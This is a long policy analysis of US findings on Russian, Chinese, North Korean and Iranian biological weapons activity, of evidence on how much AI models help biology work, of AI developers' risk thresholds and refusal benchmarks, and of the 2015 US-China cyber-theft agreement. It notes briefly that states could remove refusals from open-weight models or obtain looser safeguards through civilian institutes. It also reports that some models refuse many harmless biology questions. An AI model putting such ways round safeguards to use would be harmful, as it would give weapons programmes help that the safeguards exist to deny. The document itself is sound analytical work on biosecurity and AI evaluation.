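On Russia, the department argues that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled". Its public evidence is circumstantial. Russia has never named its military biological sites in the declarations that members of the convention exchange each year, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. It is also spending millions of dollars on the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. A government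 with a defensive programme might also renovate a virus laboratory and keep quiet about it. Russia's history makes an offensive programme more likely to begin with, but the department must be relying on unpublished intelligence to assert flatly that one exists.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (2020) contains the criticism that the report as a whole offered little evidence. The entries on Russia in the U.S. State Department's 2024 and 2025 editions are nearly identical in wording, so the repeated charge should not count as two pieces of evidence.

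The public case against North Korea is even weaker. It rests mostly on evidence of capability. The country can grow bacteria and viruses, and its State Academy of Sciences has reported work with the gene-editing technique CRISPR. In its only declaration, filed in 1990, North Korea said it had nothing to report. In its nuclear chapter, the department quotes a June 2024 treaty in which North Korea and Russia promise joint research in several fields, including biology and AI, but it draws no conclusion about biological weapons from the treaty.

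In its entry on Iran, the department attributes an offensive intention to the country, which sounds stronger than a concern. But it then describes a country that could turn legitimate health and defence research to weapons if its leaders asked, and says it does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. Without such an order, Iran would not meet the department's own definition of a programme.

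### The entry on China

China's entry contains one complaint about current toxin research and one about the past. In 2024, Chinese military medical institutions did toxin and biotechnology research that could have weapons applications. Chinese organisations also direct military research on marine toxins, the poisons that some sea creatures make. China leaves that research out of its yearly declarations.

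The United States assesses that China ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China has never declared the programme or two suspected production sites in Beijing and Lingbao, and the department has no information showing that China destroyed or converted what remained. If the dates are right, the programme broke the convention for several years after Beijing joined in 1984, but the department does not call this a violation. The department also says that China signed the convention in 1972, when the signatory was the government in Taipei.

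China has filed a declaration every year since 1989. Many countries do not; in 2024 the convention had 186 members and received just over 110 declarations. China's silence about the old programme is more telling, because it behaved differently under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and inspectors have since verified its dismantling in more than 500 inspections. Beijing can evidently admit to a past weapons programme when a treaty gives it something in return, such as a certificate that the programme is over, which the biological convention does not offer.

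Earlier editions were harsher. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview* quotes the 2005 edition, in which the department wrote that China kept "some elements of an offensive BW capability" and called this a violation. The Arms Control Association lists six countries that the 2005 edition named under the convention, which are the four in the table, Cuba and Syria. The biological chapter of the 2025 edition has no entry for Cuba or Syria. The 2025 text does not explain the difference. The department may have learned more about these countries or become more careful, or the countries may have changed.

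The smaller changes since then are hard to interpret, and an analyst who inferred a trend from the wording would be guessing. In 2024 the department wrote that China "continued to engage" in worrying activities, including "possible development of toxins for military purposes", and it raised marine toxins for the first time, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The 2025 finding uses the phrase "previously engaged" and mentions research instead of development, though the analysis a page later describes work done in 2024.

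The reports of cancelled meetings also come from earlier editions. Chinese officials failed to appear at a video conference on the subject in 2020, citing unspecified technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) described this as their first refusal in four years. They refused again the following year, according to The Washington Times (2022), and the Heritage Foundation's *China’s Secretive Work in Biotechnology* dates a further cancellation to early 2022. The 2025 edition mentions no cancellations and records only that American officials raised concerns about Chinese toxin research at a chemical weapons conference in November 2024. A government hiding a programme would want to avoid such meetings, but a government that resented American accusations about the pandemic might also want to avoid them.

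The department devotes one sentence to AI. It writes that China "probably is capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence" and machine-learning tools to advance work related to biological weapons applications. This is a modest judgement about capability, since any country with competent biologists and an internet connection could do the same. The department does not mention a Chinese project that uses AI, a model built for the purpose, or a decision to use one. Just before the sentence on AI, it says that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

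### How the wording changed in the newspapers

On 22 April 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported in its first paragraph that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", and attributed this to the State Department. The article later quotes the department's own wording, "probably is capable of using", which is a judgement about capability and not a finding of use.

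The article makes the same kind of mistake about North Korea. The department says the country can genetically engineer biological products, but the newspaper reported this as a weapons programme that includes genetically engineered agents. It also called China's old programme "declared", although the United States complains that China never declared it.

A second article The Washington Times (2025) published that day goes much further. According to its own note, a member of the paper's AI News Desk produced it with the help of AI. It says American officials found that China uses machine learning to make pathogens more dangerous and replaces physical experiments with simulation. It also says China invited international inspectors. None of this is in the department's pages on China, and anyone who relied on the article would believe that China has an AI-powered weapons programme.

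Other outlets stayed closer to the text. The Maine Wire (2025) ran a headline that assumed China had a programme, but its article explained that the department could not determine whether China was developing biological weapons. The article also said there was no evidence that China had destroyed its stockpiles. This is close to the original but suggests that stockpiles still exist, whereas the department only lacks information on what became of the old programme. The Heritage Foundation accurately described the 2022 finding as "continued concern" about China's compliance. The 2025 report does not support the claim that China violated Article I, a finding the department made about Russia and North Korea. A writer making that claim about China would have to cite something like the 2005 edition.

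The first Washington Times article also noted that the department had not mentioned the virus behind COVID-19, which the newspaper described as widely believed to come from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The omission makes sense because the convention bans work by its purpose, and a virus can escape from a laboratory where scientists were studying it to prevent disease. Such an accident would be a serious failure of biosafety, the rules and equipment that keep germs inside a laboratory, but it would not show that anyone was making a weapon. In August 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary of the intelligence agencies' views. They disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, but they judged that it was not developed as a biological weapon. The CIA has since come to favour a research-related origin, with low confidence, but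 that change concerns only how the pandemic began. At Sverdlovsk, too, the map of victims proved a leak but did not show the purpose of the work, which insiders had to reveal.

### Reading Chinese military biology from outside

Analysts without secret intelligence start with what Chinese officers and scientists publish, and must judge how much weight each text carries. Official doctrine sets out how units should fight. A textbook shows what the military teaches, while an article by one colonel may show only what he believes or wants money for. Analysts must also check whose weapons the author means, because military writers everywhere describe attacks they expect from an enemy.

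A better test is to track individual researchers. For example, a toxin researcher's affiliations, co-authors and funders over ten years may show whether that person works with hospital pharmacologists or with engineers who design munitions.

The analyst then compares the work with what a defensive programme would do. Defenders need only small amounts of dangerous material, and their work should produce antidotes, detectors or treatments. Large-scale production without a medical product would be much harder to explain as defence, and so would work on delivery. The American military's biodefence research is a useful comparison. If a Chinese project closely resembles an American one, an analyst who infers that the Chinese project is offensive has to explain why the same inference fails for the American project.

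Research on marine toxins is hard to classify as medical or military. Shellfish poisoning is an ordinary public health problem, and a painkiller that American regulators approved in 2004 derives from cone snail venom. According to The Washington Times, intelligence agencies suspect that China uses research on seafood poisoning as a cover. The department describes institutes that identify, test and characterise toxins, and at that stage medical and military work look alike. The military directs part of the research, which makes a military purpose likely, but that purpose could be to protect soldiers. Evidence about quantities or delivery would help to show whether the work is meant for weapons, but the department has published none.

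A study by the BioThreats Initiative, summarised by The Washington Times, reaches a much stronger conclusion from open sources obtained in China. It says that the Chinese military is doing secret biological weapons work and that such weapons are "part of the CCP's standard order of battle", meaning forces that the Communist Party counts on in an ordinary war, not as a last resort. The newspaper also cites *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military textbook that has a section on biology as a domain of military struggle and mentions that new kinds of biological warfare might include "specific ethnic genetic attacks". The Pentagon's 2023 review of American biodefence also noted that Chinese publications call biology a new domain of war.

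These texts are good evidence that Chinese officers think about biological warfare and expect biotechnology to change it, but they tell us little about whether China has forces organised to wage it. An analyst would need signs of units, stocks, training or delivery systems, and a textbook about what future weapons might do contains none. The passage on ethnic attacks is also ambiguous, because a strategist who feared such a weapon would describe it in much the same words as one who wanted it. The science is speculative too, since human populations overlap so much genetically that such a weapon would miss many of its targets and hit many other people.

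The State Department can draw on secret intelligence as well as the published literature, but it does not publicly assert that China has an offensive programme today. Mauroni and Cross, reading open sources, also found no proof of one. The BioThreats Initiative might be right, but its conclusion needs the kind of evidence that textbooks and journals rarely contain. The question is evidently still open in Congress, where an amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would require an assessment of China's potential to develop biological weapons.

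### The denials

China's position has changed little in decades. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, its delegation to a 1991 conference on the convention described a policy of not developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry cites a domestic law banning such weapons and a coordinating body of ministries, including the defence ministry, that oversees compliance. When the 2023 edition of the American report came out, ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin accused the United States of concocting such reports every year and told it to answer questions about its own conduct, according to Global Times (2023).

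Russia replies in a similar way. In *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2024) told the convention's members that Russia, as a depositary, consistently implements all of the convention's provisions. In *Russian envoy blames US for destroying almost all arms control agreements* (TASS), the ambassador Anatoly Antonov compared the yearly American allegations to a broken record. *Moscow reacts to U.S. State Dept report on arms control* (Johnson's Russia List) gives an older reply, that no evidence supports the biological charge. The Russian Foreign Ministry has also answered one edition of the State Department report point by point and made its own charges about American compliance.

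Russian and Chinese denials barely change the odds that either country has a biological weapons programme. Russia's complaint about missing evidence is fair when applied to the public text of the American findings, but Russia could do much to answer the charge by opening the military laboratories that it kept closed to British and American visitors in the 1990s. China could publish a history of its old programme. An innocent government would have relatively little to lose from such steps, so a refusal is somewhat stronger evidence than a denial, although governments also keep military sites closed for other reasons.

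### Would AI give a state a reason?

All four countries in the American report already employ trained biologists, and the Soviet Union built its very large programme without modern AI. AI might help such states find a promising molecule faster or save them months of reading, but it does not by itself give a government a use for the weapon.

Many strategists doubt that any major power has a biological weapons programme, but their argument is weaker than it looks. They reason that a weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and the convention forces a biological programme into hiding. China and Russia also have nuclear weapons, which work faster and more predictably. But Soviet leaders built biological weapons despite having thousands of nuclear warheads, and the State Department believes that Russia's current programme could serve a range of military objectives. Small amounts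 of a toxin might also suit a covert killing. The department notes that North Korea has used sprayers and poison pens to deliver chemical weapons and could use them for biological ones.

Blowback, the danger that a weapon also harms its users, is a strong reason to avoid contagious agents, especially for a country with crowded cities and worldwide trade links. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so the risk of blowback is a much weaker reason to avoid them and offers little reassurance about the marine toxin research in China that the department complains about.

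Deterrence depends partly on whether the victim could identify the attacker. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) give attribution its own chapter, alongside detection, response and recovery. An attacker has less to gain from striking a country that can spot an outbreak early, treat the sick and keep its industries running. In *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats*, Giordano (2026) argues that such deterrence is urgently needed and cites an estimate that China spends about $32 billion a year on the biosciences, though that total is very weak evidence about weapons.

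AI could give leaders a motive if it weakened one of these restraints, for example by making them think they could control a weapon's effects or escape blame for using it. Defenders can also use AI to design treatments and trace an outbreak, so it is unclear which side would gain. None of the American findings suggests that any leadership has made this calculation.

Even if AI only made weapons development faster, it could change what a state chooses to do. According to the United States, Iran keeps the option of a biological weapon without necessarily pursuing one. If AI shortens the time needed to produce a usable weapon, a government can wait longer before deciding to build one and needs less of a standing programme. That might reduce the number of illegal stockpiles, but it would also leave inspectors with less to find, since the scientists and laboratories would be doing lawful work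 until the government ordered a weapon.

Fear of a rival could also be the motive. NTI argued in September 2026 that perception rather than capability may drive the danger from AI and biological weapons. A government that believes its rival has an AI-powered programme may start one of its own, and a misquoted compliance report can strengthen that belief. The Soviet programme offers a precedent. Alibek, who defected from Biopreparat, recalled in his memoirs that he had believed the Americans were secretly running a programme too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

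## Trials of AI help with biology, and what they say about states

The State Department judged that China could probably use public AI tools in weapons-related biology, but it did not estimate how much the tools would help. Researchers have tried to measure that help with laboratory experiments and written tests. The best experiment so far involved beginners working alone, whereas a state can use teams of professionals.

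### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI tools.

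Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the results.

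The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

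The main result is weak evidence because so few people in either group finished the central tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual results are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The rule for updating odds shows how much a null result, a finding of no significant difference, should count here. Suppose AI doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting this, so it had a 64% chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, a test with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would find nothing 95% of the time. The null result therefore multiplies the odds of a doubling, as against no effect, by 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67. The trial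 had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the null result counts more heavily against that and multiplies those odds by about 0.28.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Together, the results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models gave beginners a very large benefit, but quite plausible that they gave a modest one.

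The participants' experiences may explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not easily tell. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

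The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved a great deal since then. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its tests had shown that the previous year's models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, but that its current models were better at complex scientific work and needed tighter safeguards.

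### Written tests and AI agents

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. The questions cover practical problems, such as why an experiment has failed and what to try next, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Most include an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. When the test's designers published it in 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the full set, roughly twice the experts' average.

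The AI group therefore had access to a model that outscored virologists on the test, yet almost none of its members completed the central tasks. The test's questions use expert vocabulary and already include the details that matter, whereas a beginner may not know which details to mention or when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can get more out of the same model, and cite studies in which AI sped up scientists' research. If they are right, the trial may understate how much AI would help a state laboratory.

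Chinese models were already close to American ones in OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which Zhang describes. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Newer models do better. All the models in the Beam report beat the human experts, with scores from 48% to 61%, on a related test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons.

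The newer tests of 2026 also examine agents, systems that use software tools and carry out several steps on their own. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to choose suitable specialised biological software for a given task, then studied how the agents handled two such tools. The agents managed the first steps, and the researchers concluded that this could lower the expertise people need to use the software. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports that agents can also write code to operate a laboratory robot.

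Such abilities might matter more to a state than to an amateur. A government laboratory may have good biologists but few people who can use protein-design software, and it is more likely than an amateur to own a robot. But these tests cover only work done on a computer, and an agent's score can depend heavily on how many tools and attempts the testers allow it. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* similarly argues that testers often fail to document the choices that determine what their results mean.

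### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

AI developers have to decide before releasing a model whether it is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if Anthropic judges that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

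| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Could not confidently rule out help to "moderately-resourced state programs" |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2, a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Still not CB-2 |

The June judgement is the most relevant to states. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", even though it fell short of CB-2. A model below that threshold can thus still be of real use to a government programme. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explained why Anthropic did not judge that model to have reached CB-2. Opus 5.5 had several of the same weaknesses as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had tested earlier, and these limited its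 ability to stand in for scarce experts.

For the November judgement, Anthropic had teams of experts work on two research scenarios with Mythos 5.2 (results quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

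The 15-day figure and the participants' statements are both guesses about what would have happened without the model. Such guesses call for caution, because in the beginners' trial the people without AI came to expect more from it, while those who had it grew less impressed. Experts may be better judges, but measuring how much time the model saved would require a comparison with similar teams working without it.

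Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. But he objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its mind, and he doubted that its method would predict a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic relies heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026.

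The higher threshold has also been reworded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The old wording was more useful for assessing states because it described a plausible government programme. A model might save such a programme years of work without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

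Other developers set their own thresholds and tests, so their ratings cannot be compared directly. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates its GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability, while Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. These ratings are also partly precautionary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted in an October 2025 update that several leading developers had strengthened their safeguards as a precaution.

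### What a study of states would have to compare

Zhang criticises developers for not making clear which attackers their tests are meant to represent, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes. The participants in the trial differed greatly from a state programme on nearly all six.

| Attribute | Participants in the trial | A state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Four hours of training in using AI | Possibly engineers who can retrain a model |
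| Knowledge of biology | At most two weeks of relevant practice | Trained scientists |
| Organisation | Each person worked alone | Teams that divide the work |
| Infrastructure | A laboratory that the researchers provided | Its own laboratories and perhaps factories |
| Money | No need to buy anything | A government budget |
| Time | Eight weeks | Years |

A state's scientists may gain less from a chatbot than beginners do, because they already know much of what it could tell them. But they may gain more if they can spot its mistakes, ask it better questions and test its suggestions in the lab. They may also want other kinds of help. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The New York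 Times reported that the company believed the work was intended for a military research institute but did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. A test of beginners doing lab work would not have measured the value of that help.

A useful study would give teams of trained scientists equal laboratories, budgets and time, but let only some of them use AI. The teams without AI would need everything else a government could provide, including specialised software and hired experts. They should also work under the secrecy of a real programme. Scientists in a covert programme cannot freely ask foreign colleagues for advice, but they can put any question to a model running on their own computers. A study that let the comparison teams consult anyone would not measure this advantage.

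It would also have to measure how long the work takes, as well as whether it succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state programme has a 90% chance of reaching its goal within ten years without AI and a 95% chance with it. The difference looks small, but if AI also cut the expected time from six years to three, that would matter a great deal to the state's rivals. Measuring the time saved on only one part of the work can exaggerate AI's effect. If reading and design take up a tenth of a six-year programme, a model that did all of it instantly would save about seven months.

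Such a study would be very hard to carry out. Researchers would be comparing teams instead of individuals, and 153 people would make only 15 teams of ten, too few to detect anything but an enormous effect. They could use only harmless substitutes for the dangerous work, and would learn little about mass production or delivery. Marshall and colleagues note that even ordinary uplift studies are expensive, slow and constrained by ethics. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls uplift beyond expert level the hardest case to measure.

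### Why smaller states may gain most

AI may make the largest difference to small and medium-sized states. Suppose a weapons project needs ten specialised skills. A large state has people with all ten, a medium-sized one has eight, and a lone beginner has one. A model that could reliably stand in for any two specialists would save the large state some time and still leave the beginner seven skills short, but it would complete the medium-sized state's team. That state would also have the laboratories and money to use the advice, and it would no longer need to recruit foreign experts, whom intelligence agencies might notice.

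This is only an argument, and the evidence for its main assumption is mixed. The trial suggests that models teach hands-on skills poorly, so a state without experienced laboratory staff might still be unable to make biological weapons. Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 implies that even its strongest model cannot yet replace the rarest experts. A small state's leaders would also need a reason to want these weapons.

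But a state with modest ambitions might try to make a known weapon, which takes less unusual expertise than a new one. Neither of Anthropic's thresholds describes this case well. CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, who probably need more help than a competent government team, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. An analyst who wants to know which states AI would help most should therefore look for those with reasonable laboratories and a few specific gaps in expertise, and find out whether current models can fill those gaps.

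### Refusals and Chinese models

A state also has to get the model to answer. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 questions to test this. Models should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users, because the answers would be dangerous or should go only to verified researchers, and answer the other 144, which are harmless or borderline. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the results can change within weeks. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the risky questions but answered only 57% of the harmless ones, up from 37% a week earlier. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered nearly all the harmless questions, and its refusals of the risky ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

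The low share of harmless questions that Claude answers shows that strict filters hinder ordinary scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers a version with looser safeguards to biomedical organisations that pass a verification process. That process has to guard against governments as well as criminals, since a state could apply through a respectable civilian institute, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work inside Biopreparat.

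There is much less public evidence about Chinese models. Hong and colleagues blocked all models except those from the three American companies, and Anthropic's threshold judgements cover only its own models. SecureBio tracks models from ten developers, but its November account discusses individual scores only for American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous biological information. He runs a competitor and gave no figures, and DeepSeek has released several newer models since.

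Even a good refusal score for a Chinese open-weight model would be weak evidence of what a state could do with it. SecureBio traced the recent changes in Claude and Grok to filters that the developers run on their own servers. A state that downloads a model can run it without such filters and train away its refusals. To judge how much an open-weight model would help a state, testers should therefore remove its refusals first and then give it to experienced scientists.

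## The 2015 American-Chinese agreement on cyber theft, and what followed

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Unlike a secret biological programme, hacking leaves traces on its victims' computers, so American security companies could count Chinese intrusions before and after the agreement. The number fell steeply, but the decline had begun more than a year before the agreement.

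### The pressure on Beijing

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant blamed Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) for years of theft from companies. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, describes what followed. Chinese officials called the accusation irresponsible, and a few months later Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance weakened Washington's position. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing commercial secrets, the first such American charges against foreign officials. Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking in April 2015, and later that year newspapers reported that his officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Nine days before the agreement, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according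 to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

### What the two presidents promised

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the agreement. Both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity and, as far as their laws allowed, to help investigate cybercrime coming from their own territory. Ministers would review this cooperation twice a year, and a hotline would be available for disputes over requests. The ministers met three times by the end of 2016. Officials reaffirmed the promises at a renamed dialogue in October 2017, but the meetings then lapsed.

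The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage. Both countries spy on foreign governments, armed forces and defence contractors, and neither offered to stop. The agreement also did not prohibit either side from gaining hidden access to the other's power stations or water systems. The two governments did welcome a July 2015 United Nations expert report that included a voluntary norm against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure, but entering a power station's network and waiting does not in itself cause such damage.

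The agreement provided for no inspections or penalties, but Obama added a threat at the joint press conference, transcribed in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He said the question now was "are words followed by actions", and he kept open the option of sanctions for both past and future hacking. Obama also reported, and accepted, Xi's statement that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

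To prove a breach, an accuser therefore had to show that a theft took place, that the Chinese government carried it out or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. Purpose is the hardest of these to prove, as it is under the Biological Weapons Convention. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, which could serve military, security or economic ends. An investigator may see the files leave a network without knowing who in China will use them.

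### Counting intrusions

FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 network intrusions by these groups, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The data came from its customers and from victims who had hired its investigators, so the count depends on who bought its services. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

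The monthly figures apparently include every intrusion active that month, since 70 in one month would otherwise be a very large share of 262. One long intrusion could then be counted in many months, and part of the fall might only mean that victims were removing intruders sooner. The figures for the most recent months were probably also too low, because victims in those years often took months to notice an intruder. But that delay cannot explain a decline that started two years before FireEye published its study.

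Break-ins continued after the agreement. In the months up to March 2016, one group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. In April and May, three other groups entered the networks of four firms in the semiconductor business, though FireEye saw no data theft there.

Explanations for the fall varied. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye gave more weight to Xi's military reforms, public exposure and American pressure. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) mentioned the possibility that Chinese hackers had become much better at avoiding detection.

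Later assessments help to test this last explanation. CyberScoop reported that in 2017 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, told senators that security experts were still seeing Chinese activity at "volumes significantly lower" than before the agreement. *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), a report by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, also found lower volumes. If the hackers had only been hiding better, investigators should by then have discovered many old break-ins from 2015 and 2016.

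| Observation | The agreement | Military reform | Exposure and US pressure | Better concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall began in mid-2014 | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Steep drop in the summer of 2015 | Fits | Fits less well | Fits | Fits less well |
| No coordinated change in the groups' methods | Fits less well | Fits less well | Fits | Fits less well |
| Volumes still lower in 2017 and 2018 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits less well |

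American pressure is the explanation with the least evidence against it. The fall began around the time of the indictments, and NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* dates the most dramatic drop to the months before the summit, when sanctions seemed likely. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become head of FireEye, credited the indictments and the 2013 report, though Mandiant had written that report. FireEye also suggested that Beijing might have ordered a pause to avoid embarrassing headlines during Xi's visit.

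Military reform probably contributed too. Xi took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private hacking jobs. The reorganisation that gave the PLA a new cyber branch came only at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline. These causes overlapped too closely to separate using a monthly count, but the count does show that the agreement did not start the decline and, at most, helped to keep the numbers down afterwards.

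### Had the theft resumed, or never stopped?

American officials disagreed about compliance for much of 2018. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) claimed that China had violated the agreement. In July, according to Mitchell's *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (2018), the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" the matter. In November, USTR's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) found that the cyber theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March.

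USTR relied mainly on public statements by security companies. CrowdStrike reported that Chinese state hacking was increasing, and FireEye reported that dormant groups had become active again. Experts also said that the hackers had switched to generic tools, which make attribution harder. USTR also cited a Carbon Black survey in which 68% of incident responders named China as the source of attacks they were seeing. The survey recorded their impressions and did not separate commercial theft from other spying. USTR had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese imports that year, partly because of hacking, so it had an interest in finding that the hacking continued.

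The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's finding of lower volumes and USTR's finding can both be right, because hacking could have risen in 2018 and still been well below its 2014 level. The center added that most detected operations against American industry targeted defence contractors or IT and communications firms. Spying on a defence contractor for military purposes did not break the agreement, but a break-in at an IT firm might have, depending on which of its customers the hackers were after.

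The criminal cases are more specific, but some are weaker evidence about the agreement than officials implied. In October 2018 the Justice Department charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers working for them with stealing designs for a jet engine that a Chinese state company also wanted to build. The charges closely fit the definition of commercial theft, but the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before Xi made his promise.

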